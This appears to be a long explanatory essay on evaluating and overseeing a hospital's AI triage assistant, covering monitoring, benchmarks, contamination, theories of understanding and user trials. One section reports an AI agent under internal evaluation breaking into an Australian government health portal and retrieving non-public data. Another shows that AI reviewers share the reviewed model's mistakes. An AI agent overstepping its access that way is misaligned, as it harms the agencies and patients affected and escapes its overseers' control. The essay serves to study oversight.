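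Nobody can read 100,000 conversations a week, so a classifier would have to select the suspicious ones. Ten of the 100,000 contain the failure. If the classifier flags nine of those ten and 1% of the harmless conversations, it flags about 1,009 in total, more than 99% of them false alarms. At two minutes each, a reviewer at the developer could read them all in 34 hours and find the nine failures. If each hospital reviewed its own flagged conversations instead, its nurse would get about five a week and find a real failure only about once every five months, so she might well stop taking the alarms seriously.

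### Using one AI system to check another

A language model can read every conversation in more depth than a simple classifier can, and K Health planned to have a separate AI agent do this for Hartford's chatbot. This helps less if the reviewing model makes the same mistakes as the model it reviews.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine models as judges and 39 as candidates. The candidates answered up to 8,707 difficult questions in their own words, and each judge marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. The candidates also took a multiple-choice version, which measured their actual accuracy and how much their mistakes overlapped with the judges'.

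To measure the overlap, the researchers had to allow for agreement by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Suppose the results actually match on 91%. The similarity score is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

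A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues refined this older measure so that it no longer counts two different wrong answers as agreement and reflects how confident each model was.

AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy explained part of this, because more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more. But when the researchers controlled for accuracy, every judge still showed a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

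Suppose the hospital's assistant gives 100 wrong answers, and the AI reviewer normally misses 10% of errors. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, about ten wrong answers get through. If the reviewer would have made 60 of the same mistakes and so approves them, about 64 get through, made up of those 60 and about four of the other 40. The hospital's report would still show that software had checked every conversation.

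Buying the reviewer from another company may help, but Goel and colleagues found the bias between models from different families too. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The study used models from 2024 to grade exam answers, so newer models given a hospital's triage protocols might do better. A hospital can test this by planting known errors among the drafts and counting how many the AI reviewer catches.

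### Why the records are hard to combine

In principle, the hospital could supply the outcomes, the developer could look for the same failure elsewhere, and the vendor could connect the two. Rao and colleagues describe several barriers to this, including the lack of ground truth.

Investigations are also harder because different organizations hold the records. To reconstruct one bad answer, an investigator might need the nurse's changes from the hospital, the flowchart from the vendor, the request from the cloud company and the model version from the developer. If each organization numbers its records differently, matching them can take days. A single reference number attached to a conversation in all four systems would avoid much of this work, but the organizations would have to agree on it before anything went wrong.

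Privacy is a more difficult barrier. Logs can contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and a vendor may have promised its customers not to share anything. Removing names may not be enough. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the time and details of an AI agent's actions could identify its user. In a small town, a log entry such as "chest pain, 3 a.m., 4 March" might identify a patient.

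Even where the law allows sharing, a company that fears lawsuits may not share what it knows. A report can also reveal how the company's product works, while much of the benefit goes to other companies' customers. Workshop participants asked which information should go up the chain to developers and which should come down, and where to report a model's bad behaviour rather than an ordinary security flaw. After the DseWiki case, OpenAI likewise said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

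Monitoring also costs money and can make the product worse. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept slower or slightly less capable agents to keep them easy to monitor. A customer comparing two products will notice immediately which is slower but may never learn which is easier to monitor.

### Eighty-three days in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare. The agent was not a deployed system, and no customer was using it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) attributes this and other breaches of Australian government websites to "internal training and evaluation", while a spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* referred only to an internal evaluation, so the agent was probably being tested.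 The case still shows that a developer can take a long time to notice and report a failure even when it controls the whole system.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from another agency, then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

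| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
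| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other central bodies have heard | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it was searching old records after the Hugging Face attack. It then waited at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned to notify people even with partial information.

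Services Australia controlled the portal but missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed with the suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also look into why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

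Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have told the inquiry they would welcome one. A reporting deadline that started when OpenAI discovered the breach could have removed most of that wait, but only better monitoring could have shortened the weeks before the discovery. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. He said this allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

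OpenAI is also searching its records back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. A vendor with a dozen staff could not afford that, so it would have to rely on alerts that catch problems as they happen.

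## What it means to ask whether a system understands

Even a good alarm goes off only after some patients have had bad advice. Before the hospital extends the assistant to new patients or complaints, it would like to know whether the assistant's good record will continue, which depends partly on why the assistant's answers have been right.

Suppose two assistants each recognise 98% of the heart attacks in a test. One considers the type of pain along with the patient's age and other symptoms. The other relies on the word "crushing", which most of the heart attack patients in its training examples used. If the test patients describe their pain the same way, the hospital can't tell the assistants apart by their scores. But when it opens the service to heart attack patients who say "tight" or "heavy", the second assistant will tell some of them to stay at home.

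*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a similar case. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan, and the models predicted a taxi's next turn almost perfectly. When the researchers introduced unusual but possible detours, performance collapsed. They then reconstructed the street map implied by the predictions and found it full of impossible streets and flyovers. The models had learned the routes that drivers usually take, which looked the same as knowing the city until a detour came up.

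### Three views of understanding

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that manipulating symbols by rules is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up which symbols to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer also manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the symbols either.

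The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room. The whole system, including the rule book and his notes, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outside the room. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics replied that his head would then contain a second system whose understanding he didn't share, and the two sides still disagree.

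Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, so his conclusion that it doesn't understand Chinese gives an overseer no reason to expect mistakes. A hospital manager could accept that conclusion and still put the room in charge of Chinese-speaking patients.

Bender and Koller (2020) proposed a version in which a lack of understanding does lead to mistakes. An octopus taps the cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders from the messages alone. Its small talk is convincing, but it fails when the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear, because it has never had access to the things the words refer to. One reply, which van Duijn and colleagues summarise, is that many words, such as "justice" or "prime number", get their meaning largely from their relations to other words, which a model can learn from text.

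The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a different view, which he called "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he pointed out that termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan. Similarly, a calculator can do arithmetic without knowing what a number is. Dennett thought comprehension came in degrees and was built up from many competences, rather than being an extra ingredient that termites lack.

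Competence of this kind can be narrow. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett retold the story of a digger wasp that leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, inspects the inside, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In one account she repeated this forty times. Other observers have seen wasps stop repeating the inspection, so real wasps are probably more flexible than the story suggests.

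On a third view, understanding is a matter of degree, and a system shows it by what it reliably does. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and conscious understanding that people have. He thinks current models have a good deal of functional understanding in limited domains and none of the other kind. He would ask which tasks a system can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind.

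A system can also have only part of a concept. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) breaks having a concept into separate operations, and notes that a system can sort things into broad categories without drawing fine distinctions. The hospital's assistant might reliably tell chest complaints from skin complaints but confuse heartburn with a heart attack.

Some results fit this graded view well. In one experiment that van Duijn and colleagues cite, GPT-4 correctly decoded messages in a simple code 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the code worked the same way in both cases. A system with no grasp of the code would have decoded almost none of the unlikely sentences, while one that had fully mastered it would have done about equally well on both. Newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate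 steps before answering, do much better, but likely sentences are still easier for them.

### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a person's underlying ability, from performance, how the person uses it on a given occasion. Someone who knows the grammar of a language can still make mistakes when tired. A parrot can say a grammatical sentence without having learned any grammar.

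Psychologists have to allow for this when they test whether children can track what other people believe. In a classic test, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and someone moves it while he is out. The child has to say where Maxi will look. A child who gets this wrong may have thought that Maxi could read minds, or may have misunderstood the question.

The same problem arises with language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a version in which a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that a person who saw the closed bag would expect chocolate. When Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, the model often still gave that answer, although anyone could now see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that the model probably couldn't track beliefs. But Pi and colleagues (2025) found that many such errors disappeared when they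 spelled out what the change implied, for example that people can see through a transparent bag, so part of the problem was that the model lacked knowledge about bags.

This distinction helps the hospital choose a remedy. If the assistant gives good advice only when someone spells out the obvious, the vendor might fix the problem by adding a sentence to the standing instructions, whereas a missing ability might require a different model. But the distinction doesn't excuse the failure, because patients won't spell out the obvious and so will get bad advice.

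Suppose a model with some ability gets 95% of yes-or-no questions right, and a model without it guesses. If the hospital initially thinks its model is as likely to have the ability as not, one right answer raises the probability that it does from 50% to 66%, and one wrong answer lowers it to 9%. Five right answers in a row raise it to 96%. But if a model without the ability can get the answers right another way, for instance because it saw the questions during training, even a hundred right answers may prove very little.

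### Why exams work for people

An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, yet people who pass usually know the subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that this is because human misunderstandings are few and follow patterns. A student who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

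They put this formally. An interpretation *f* of a concept labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and only one interpretation, *c*, is correct. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A small set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if the following is true for every *f* in *H*:

if *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

In other words, nobody who misunderstands the concept in a human way can answer all the questions in *S* correctly. But this guarantee covers only interpretations in *H*. If a model misunderstands the concept in a way that no person would, it can still pass the exam. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a "potemkin", after the fake villages made only of façades.

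"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" looks for "potemkins", cases where a model can define a concept but can't use it. It tests 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, treating a correct definition as what would show understanding in a person. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts by judging whether an example was valid, producing an example that met certain constraints, and editing one so that it did or didn't qualify. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

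The table shows how often each model was wrong about concepts that it had defined correctly. For judging examples, guessing would give an error rate of 50%. (Mancoridis and colleagues publish those figures doubled, so that guessing scores 1.)

| Model | Judging examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
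| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

A model might make such mistakes because it has a consistent but wrong idea of the concept, as the haiku student does. To check, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, so it had no consistent idea of the concept. o3-mini, a reasoning model, contradicted itself only 1.5% of the time.

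The researchers also tested models on questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. When a model got one right, it had to write related questions, answer them and mark the answers. Claude 3.5 correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a new one whose correct answer was "third cousins". It gave that answer but then marked it wrong. On average, the models marked answers incorrectly 31% of the time.

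### How far the Potemkin results reach

The weakest part of the study is the comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, and they support this with examples of mistakes that no such person would make. They don't report error rates for people on the same tasks. Teachers know many students who can recite a definition but can't apply it, and van Duijn and colleagues point out that few people who know the rules of chess can play out several moves in their heads. If people often fail this way too, a correct definition isn't enough to show understanding, and some of the models' failures are less strange than they look.

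Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by simulating a stricter exam, in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly to pass. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples, so the problem isn't just that asking for a definition is too easy a test.

Some of the errors on psychological biases may also be disagreements with the recruited experts, who decided the right answers. The models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and it is harder to be sure that a stranger has fallen for the sunk cost fallacy than that two words don't rhyme.

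The models are also old. The newest in the table dates from early 2025, and reasoning models have become much more capable since. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models more robust on tests of belief like the ones above. The Potemkin results on reasoning are mixed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hardly ever contradicted itself but tied for the worst score at editing examples.

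Newer models can still be sensitive to wording. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) tested six models from the GPT-5 and Claude families on problems in both formal and scientific wording. Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended solution in every formal case and GPT-5.5 in 73% of them, but the scientific wording affected the Claude models more than the GPT models. The study didn't compare how well models define concepts with how well they use them, so it can't show whether the Potemkin error rates have fallen.

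If a vendor advertises that its AI assistant has passed a nursing exam, a hospital can't conclude from this what it would conclude about a nurse who passed. The exam's questions are meant to catch the mistakes nursing students make, and the assistant may make different ones.

### The facsimile problem

Moral judgement raises the same difficulty in a form that is harder to test. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature* in February 2026. The paper distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance means giving morally acceptable answers, and competence means giving them because of the considerations that matter morally. The paper's "facsimile problem" is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, and its answers alone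 may not reveal this.

Suppose a patient's sister asks the hospital's assistant what is wrong with him, and it refuses because his medical information is confidential. It may have considered who has a right to know, or it may have reproduced the usual reply to curious relatives. A test could distinguish the two by making the sister his legal guardian, who needs the information to consent to his treatment. Haas and colleagues want more evaluations like this, which try to show that a model is incompetent, in addition to those that look for evidence of competence.

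The assistant's explanation doesn't settle whether it understands. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers biased a model's answers and the model produced plausible reasons that never mentioned the bias. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) proposes that training models to behave well may teach them the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it in people. On the other side, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies that found moral concepts represented inside models, but also others in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

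One could object that people also invent reasons for their moral judgements afterwards, and nobody demands proof of competence from them. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. That may be true of the questions people usually ask them. But hospitals know from long experience how loyalty, fatigue or fear of a manager leads nurses to misjudge moral situations, and have designed their procedures to account for these errors. They have no comparable experience with models.

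Moral tests also often lack an agreed right answer. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) criticise existing studies for scoring models mainly on their verdicts, when reasonable people disagree about many of those verdicts. They would assess the quality and consistency of the reasoning instead. That is sensible, but it relies on the explanations that the facsimile problem makes suspect. An evaluator would therefore also have to check whether changing the stated reasons changes the verdict.

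The problem matters most when a model makes many moral decisions with little supervision. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Haas's co-author Joshua May works, gives the example of allocating organ transplants. An assistant that only drafts messages for a nurse needs less proof of moral competence, provided the nurse has time to read them.

### A question the hospital can answer

The hospital can ask whether the assistant's ability holds across the changes this use will bring, without having to decide whether Searle was right.

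The hospital can list many of those changes in advance. Patients will describe the same pain in different words and languages, some will be children, flu will arrive in winter, and the developer will release new versions of the model. For each change, the hospital can check whether the advice stays correct, changing only when it should.

How often the assistant is right depends on the mix of cases as well as on its ability. Suppose it is right in 98% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, it will be right 94.2% of the time. If the hospital offers it in a town where three cases in ten are unfamiliar, its accuracy falls to 86.6% and its error rate more than doubles, although the software is the same.

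Lin recommends testing the whole deployed configuration, including the instructions, the reference material and the way people work with the system. In a 2024 trial he cites, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a later trial using the same cases, the doctor and the AI each assessed the patient independently before the AI combined their views. Accuracy was 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for doctors with conventional resources. So a result from one way of working with a model may not carry over to another.

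No hospital can list every change, and real understanding would be most valuable for the changes it misses. A nurse who understands why a heart attack causes pain in the arm can often handle a description she has never heard before. Researchers can sometimes find evidence of a similar grasp by looking inside a model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the board position from its internal activity, and when they edited the position encoded there, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. So the model was using a representation of the board and hadn't just memorised common sequences.

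Such evidence is still rare for large commercial models, and a hospital usually can't gather it. But the hospital can restrict the assistant to the kinds of patients and complaints for which it has tested the advice, and send everyone else to a nurse.

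## Tests that separate real competence from its imitation

Before the hospital decides which patients and complaints the assistant should handle, it needs to know how to interpret the assistant's test results. Suppose the vendor advertises a score of 92% on a nursing exam. The hospital rewords the questions, and the score falls to 78%. In a pilot with real patients, the assistant gives the right advice only 60% of the time. The assistant may have memorised the exam, and 60% may be its true ability, but each drop has other possible causes, and they call for different remedies.

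### Whether the model has seen the questions

Many exam questions are on the web, along with their answers. Developers train models on web text, so a model's training data may include the questions it is later tested on, a problem known as contamination. The direct way to check is to search the training data, but few developers publish it, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for such signs in 513 MMLU questions and six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They searched the web for each question and counted it as contaminated if the results included the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this test, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. They also estimated that contamination had added about four points to the models' accuracy,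 but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and by 0.4, so the estimate doesn't measure how much the models benefited.

They then hid one word of each question, or one of its wrong answers, and asked the models to fill the gap. On average, the models came close enough on at least one of these tasks for 72.5% of the questions, which Reddy M and Karmakar treat as strong evidence of memorisation. This seems too strong, because they compare the models' guesses at missing words with words picked at random from the whole vocabulary. A reader can guess "aspirin" in "the paramedic gave him 300 mg of ____ for his chest pain" without having seen the sentence before.

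Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ran into this problem with a similar test. Their model recovered 43% to 70% of the hidden words in pairs of sentences, mostly by copying them from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the pair, the rate fell to 23% to 35%, and no set of questions stood out as memorised.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested current models more carefully, using medical exam questions. They showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to write the question. An AI judge then decided whether the result matched the real question. In a trial run, the judge had accepted 119 of 120 true matches and rejected all 156 false ones. The two best models reconstructed slightly more than a quarter of the questions.

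Across twelve models, accuracy was on average 7.4 points higher on the questions a model could reconstruct. If a model can reconstruct 27% of an exam, that advantage raises its overall score by 0.27 × 7.4, or about two points, so memory of this kind can't explain most of a high score. But a model may have learned from a question without being able to reconstruct it, and it can sometimes work out a question it has never seen from the answer choices, such as a list of four tuberculosis drugs.

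### Changing the wording and the format

A tester can change the question and see whether the score holds, instead of asking what a model has seen. For 100 more MMLU questions, Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One paraphrased the question, and the other replaced key names with descriptions, so that "Napoleon" might become "the French general who lost at Waterloo". Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The drop from the originals to the indirect versions is seven points, but their breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points, and they don't explain the difference. Accuracy fell most on law and ethics questions, by about 20 points each.

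A model could show this pattern because it relied on familiar wording or because the rewritten questions were harder. Someone who reads "the general who lost at Waterloo" instead of "Napoleon" has to identify him before answering. Reddy M and Karmakar don't report having people check that the rewritten questions were clear and kept the same answers. GPT-4o's score rose by almost nine points on the paraphrases, perhaps because it had written them, though with 100 questions the rise could also be due to chance.

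DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four choices, though its developer had reported about 91% on the full benchmark. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that R1 had memorised the questions in an unusual, compressed form. A simpler explanation is that the low score came from their testing software, which failed to extract R1's answers from its long written reasoning.

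Removing the answer choices has a much larger effect. When Nananukul and Kejriwal did this for 2,576 medical questions, the twelve models' average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Two models that Google had specialised for medicine lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points. This matters for the hospital because a patient's case doesn't come with four possible diagnoses to choose from.

Lucky guesses explain only part of the fall. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among four choices on the rest. Its score is then

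*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

A score of 82.3% implies that *k* is 76.4%, so guessing would account for about six of the 31 points. The models probably also used the choices to rule out answers or to recognise one they couldn't have produced. But some of the fall may come from the marking. An open question can have several reasonable answers, such as a broader or narrower name for the same disease, while the answer key lists only one. An independent expert agreed with the AI judge on 49 of 50 verdicts, which makes gross marking errors unlikely but doesn't show that every question still made sense without its choices.

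### Fresh questions and shortcuts

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects new clinical cases every week from online medical communities. The best of 38 models scored 39.2%, and 84% of the models did worse on cases that postdate their training data than on older ones. The low scores aren't comparable with exam results, because the benchmark marks each answer against a detailed list of criteria. The drop on newer cases is consistent with models having seen older cases in training, but the newer cases might also be harder, or medical advice might have changed since the models were trained.

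The hospital's own recent triage calls are an even better source of fresh questions because they have never been online. The hospital would have to remove anything that identifies a patient and make sure the vendor doesn't train on the questions afterwards.

Even on new questions, an AI system can rely on shortcuts, which are clues that reveal the answer without requiring the ability the test is meant to measure. In MNLI, a well-known language test, the system must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never". A simple program given only the second sentence got 54.3% of the answers right, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

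Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested how much models depend on such clues by deleting every noun, which leaves many items too garbled for people to answer. They then calculated how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

*R* = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (score on intact items − chance)

The open model OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3% on the intact items and kept 70% of its advantage without nouns, so it was still right about 72% of the time. Every system that answered without first reasoning kept between 36% and 72% of its advantage on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a similar test whose writers had tried to fool strong models.

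Memory was a plausible reason, since MNLI is old and widely copied. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which the models couldn't have seen. Some items imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "never", the MNLI-style items became harder than the others for every model they tested this way. Shortcuts explain this pattern much better than memory does.

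But a shortcut in the test doesn't prove that the models need it. With the sentences intact, they got 93% to 98% of the clue-free items right, so they could do the task without the clues. These percentages are rough because one volunteer labelled most of the items and the clue-free sentences were longer.

For the assistant, a shortcut test could start with real descriptions of heart attacks. A nurse replaces "crushing" with "tight" and checks that the advice stays the same. She then deletes the description of the pain, leaving only the patient's age and sex. If the assistant still sends the same patients to the emergency department, it may be making little use of their symptoms, but it could also be using age appropriately, since age affects the risk. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a similar pattern on yes-or-no biomedical questions. Models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage when all the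 evidence they were supposed to read was removed, most likely because they had already learned the relevant medicine.

### Auditing the test itself

Some tests have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models, so a buyer often can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

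Benchmarks that borrow from exams also share the exams' limitations. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model handles larger ones. A nursing exam similarly leaves out whatever its writers assume every nurse can do, such as noticing that a patient is too breathless to finish a sentence.

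A hospital can turn several of the review's eight recommendations into questions for the vendor. It can ask how the exam defines the skill it tests, who chose the questions, whether anyone checked if those questions were in the assistant's training data, and what the wrong answers have in common. A mediocre score may be good enough if most of the mistakes concern drug doses and the hospital won't let the assistant discuss doses, but even a very good score may not be enough if most of them concern chest pain.

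The review covers papers only up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. One expert coded most of the papers, and when two experts coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately. The review also doesn't measure how much each weakness changed the scores, so a benchmark with a vague definition might still rank models correctly.

One way to check whether a benchmark measures the ability it claims to measure is to compare it with other benchmarks. Two tests of the same ability should give similar results, and tests of different abilities shouldn't match too closely. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this idea to 56 benchmarks. If a model's score on a triage exam could be predicted almost perfectly from a general reading test, a hospital would learn little from the exam about how well the model handles triage.

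An audit can also look for errors in the answer key. In the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, all twelve models missed 107 of the 3,076 questions. The researchers flagged those on which at least eight models had chosen the same answer, because the models might be right and the key wrong. Different models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove the key wrong, and a doctor has to review each flagged question.

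### Trials with real users

Exam questions state the relevant facts clearly, but patients forget to mention that they take blood thinners, or they describe chest pain as indigestion. Only a trial with people can show how much this affects an AI system's advice.

Andrew Bean, who led the benchmark review, also led the best-known trial of this kind. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), 1,298 members of the public took part. On their own, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. These people did no better than a control group that could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

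Participants also had to decide where to seek care, which is closer to what the hospital's assistant does. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time and the participants less than 44.2%, so the gap was about 12 points instead of 60. A vendor that quoted only the models' 94.9% would greatly overstate their skill at triage.

The trial shows that people can get poor results from a model that does well on its own, but its exact figures are out of date because it used models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). The participants were also acting out written scenarios, and someone really in pain might describe it better, or be too frightened to describe it well.

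In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, used the Fitbit app to randomly assign 13,917 people with real symptoms to one of five versions of a symptom assistant built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information, for instance by asking when the pain started or what made it worse. The assistant was counted as accurate if its five suggested diagnoses included the one the participant later reported. By this measure, the four versions that drew out more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Accuracy did not clearly depend on whether the questions followed a standard medical interview or the model chose its own.

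This suggests that a vendor can recover some of the accuracy an assistant loses with real users by making it ask more questions. Doctors have long relied on such questions. In a 1975 study of 80 outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases.

In 517 SymptomAI cases, the assistant's lists of possible conditions were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, but the doctors couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone. Only 1,228 participants, about one in eleven, reported a diagnosis, and the researchers had to take their word for it. Most importantly, the study measured whether the assistant listed the right condition, whereas Bean's trial measured whether the person ended up with the right answer. The newer result therefore doesn't show that the earlier problem has gone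 away.

### Whether people can follow the advice

An assistant can understand a patient's situation and still give useless advice. If a woman writes at 3 a.m. that she has chest pain and is alone with two small children, "drive to the emergency department" may be medically sensible but impossible for her to follow.

Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *HearsayBench*, score these two things separately. They wrote 400 messages from people whose options are limited by law, poverty, disability or the power of others, without stating the limits outright. In one example, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, and a model that misses this might tell her to apply for an emergency visa. The comprehension score reflects how well the model infers the person's situation. The capability score reflects whether the person could actually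 do what the model recommends. (The term comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who judged people's well-being by what they are able to do, and has nothing to do with the model's own abilities.)

All 15 models scored lower on capability than on comprehension, by 24% on average. The gap was only 5% for the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, which scored 4.41 out of 5 on comprehension and 4.17 on capability. Safety scores were even lower, and no model averaged more than 3.1 out of 5. Better models also tended to have a wider gap between how caring their advice sounded and how safe it was to follow, so a caring tone isn't good evidence that advice is safe.

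A 4 for comprehension and a 4 for capability don't necessarily represent equally good work, since the standard for capability may be stricter. The main judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was also one of the models under test. Its scores agreed well with those of people from the regions concerned on a sample of answers. A second AI judge gave similar scores, but it was under test too. Differences between models are more convincing than the size of any one model's gap between comprehension and capability, because the same judge applied the same standard to all of them.

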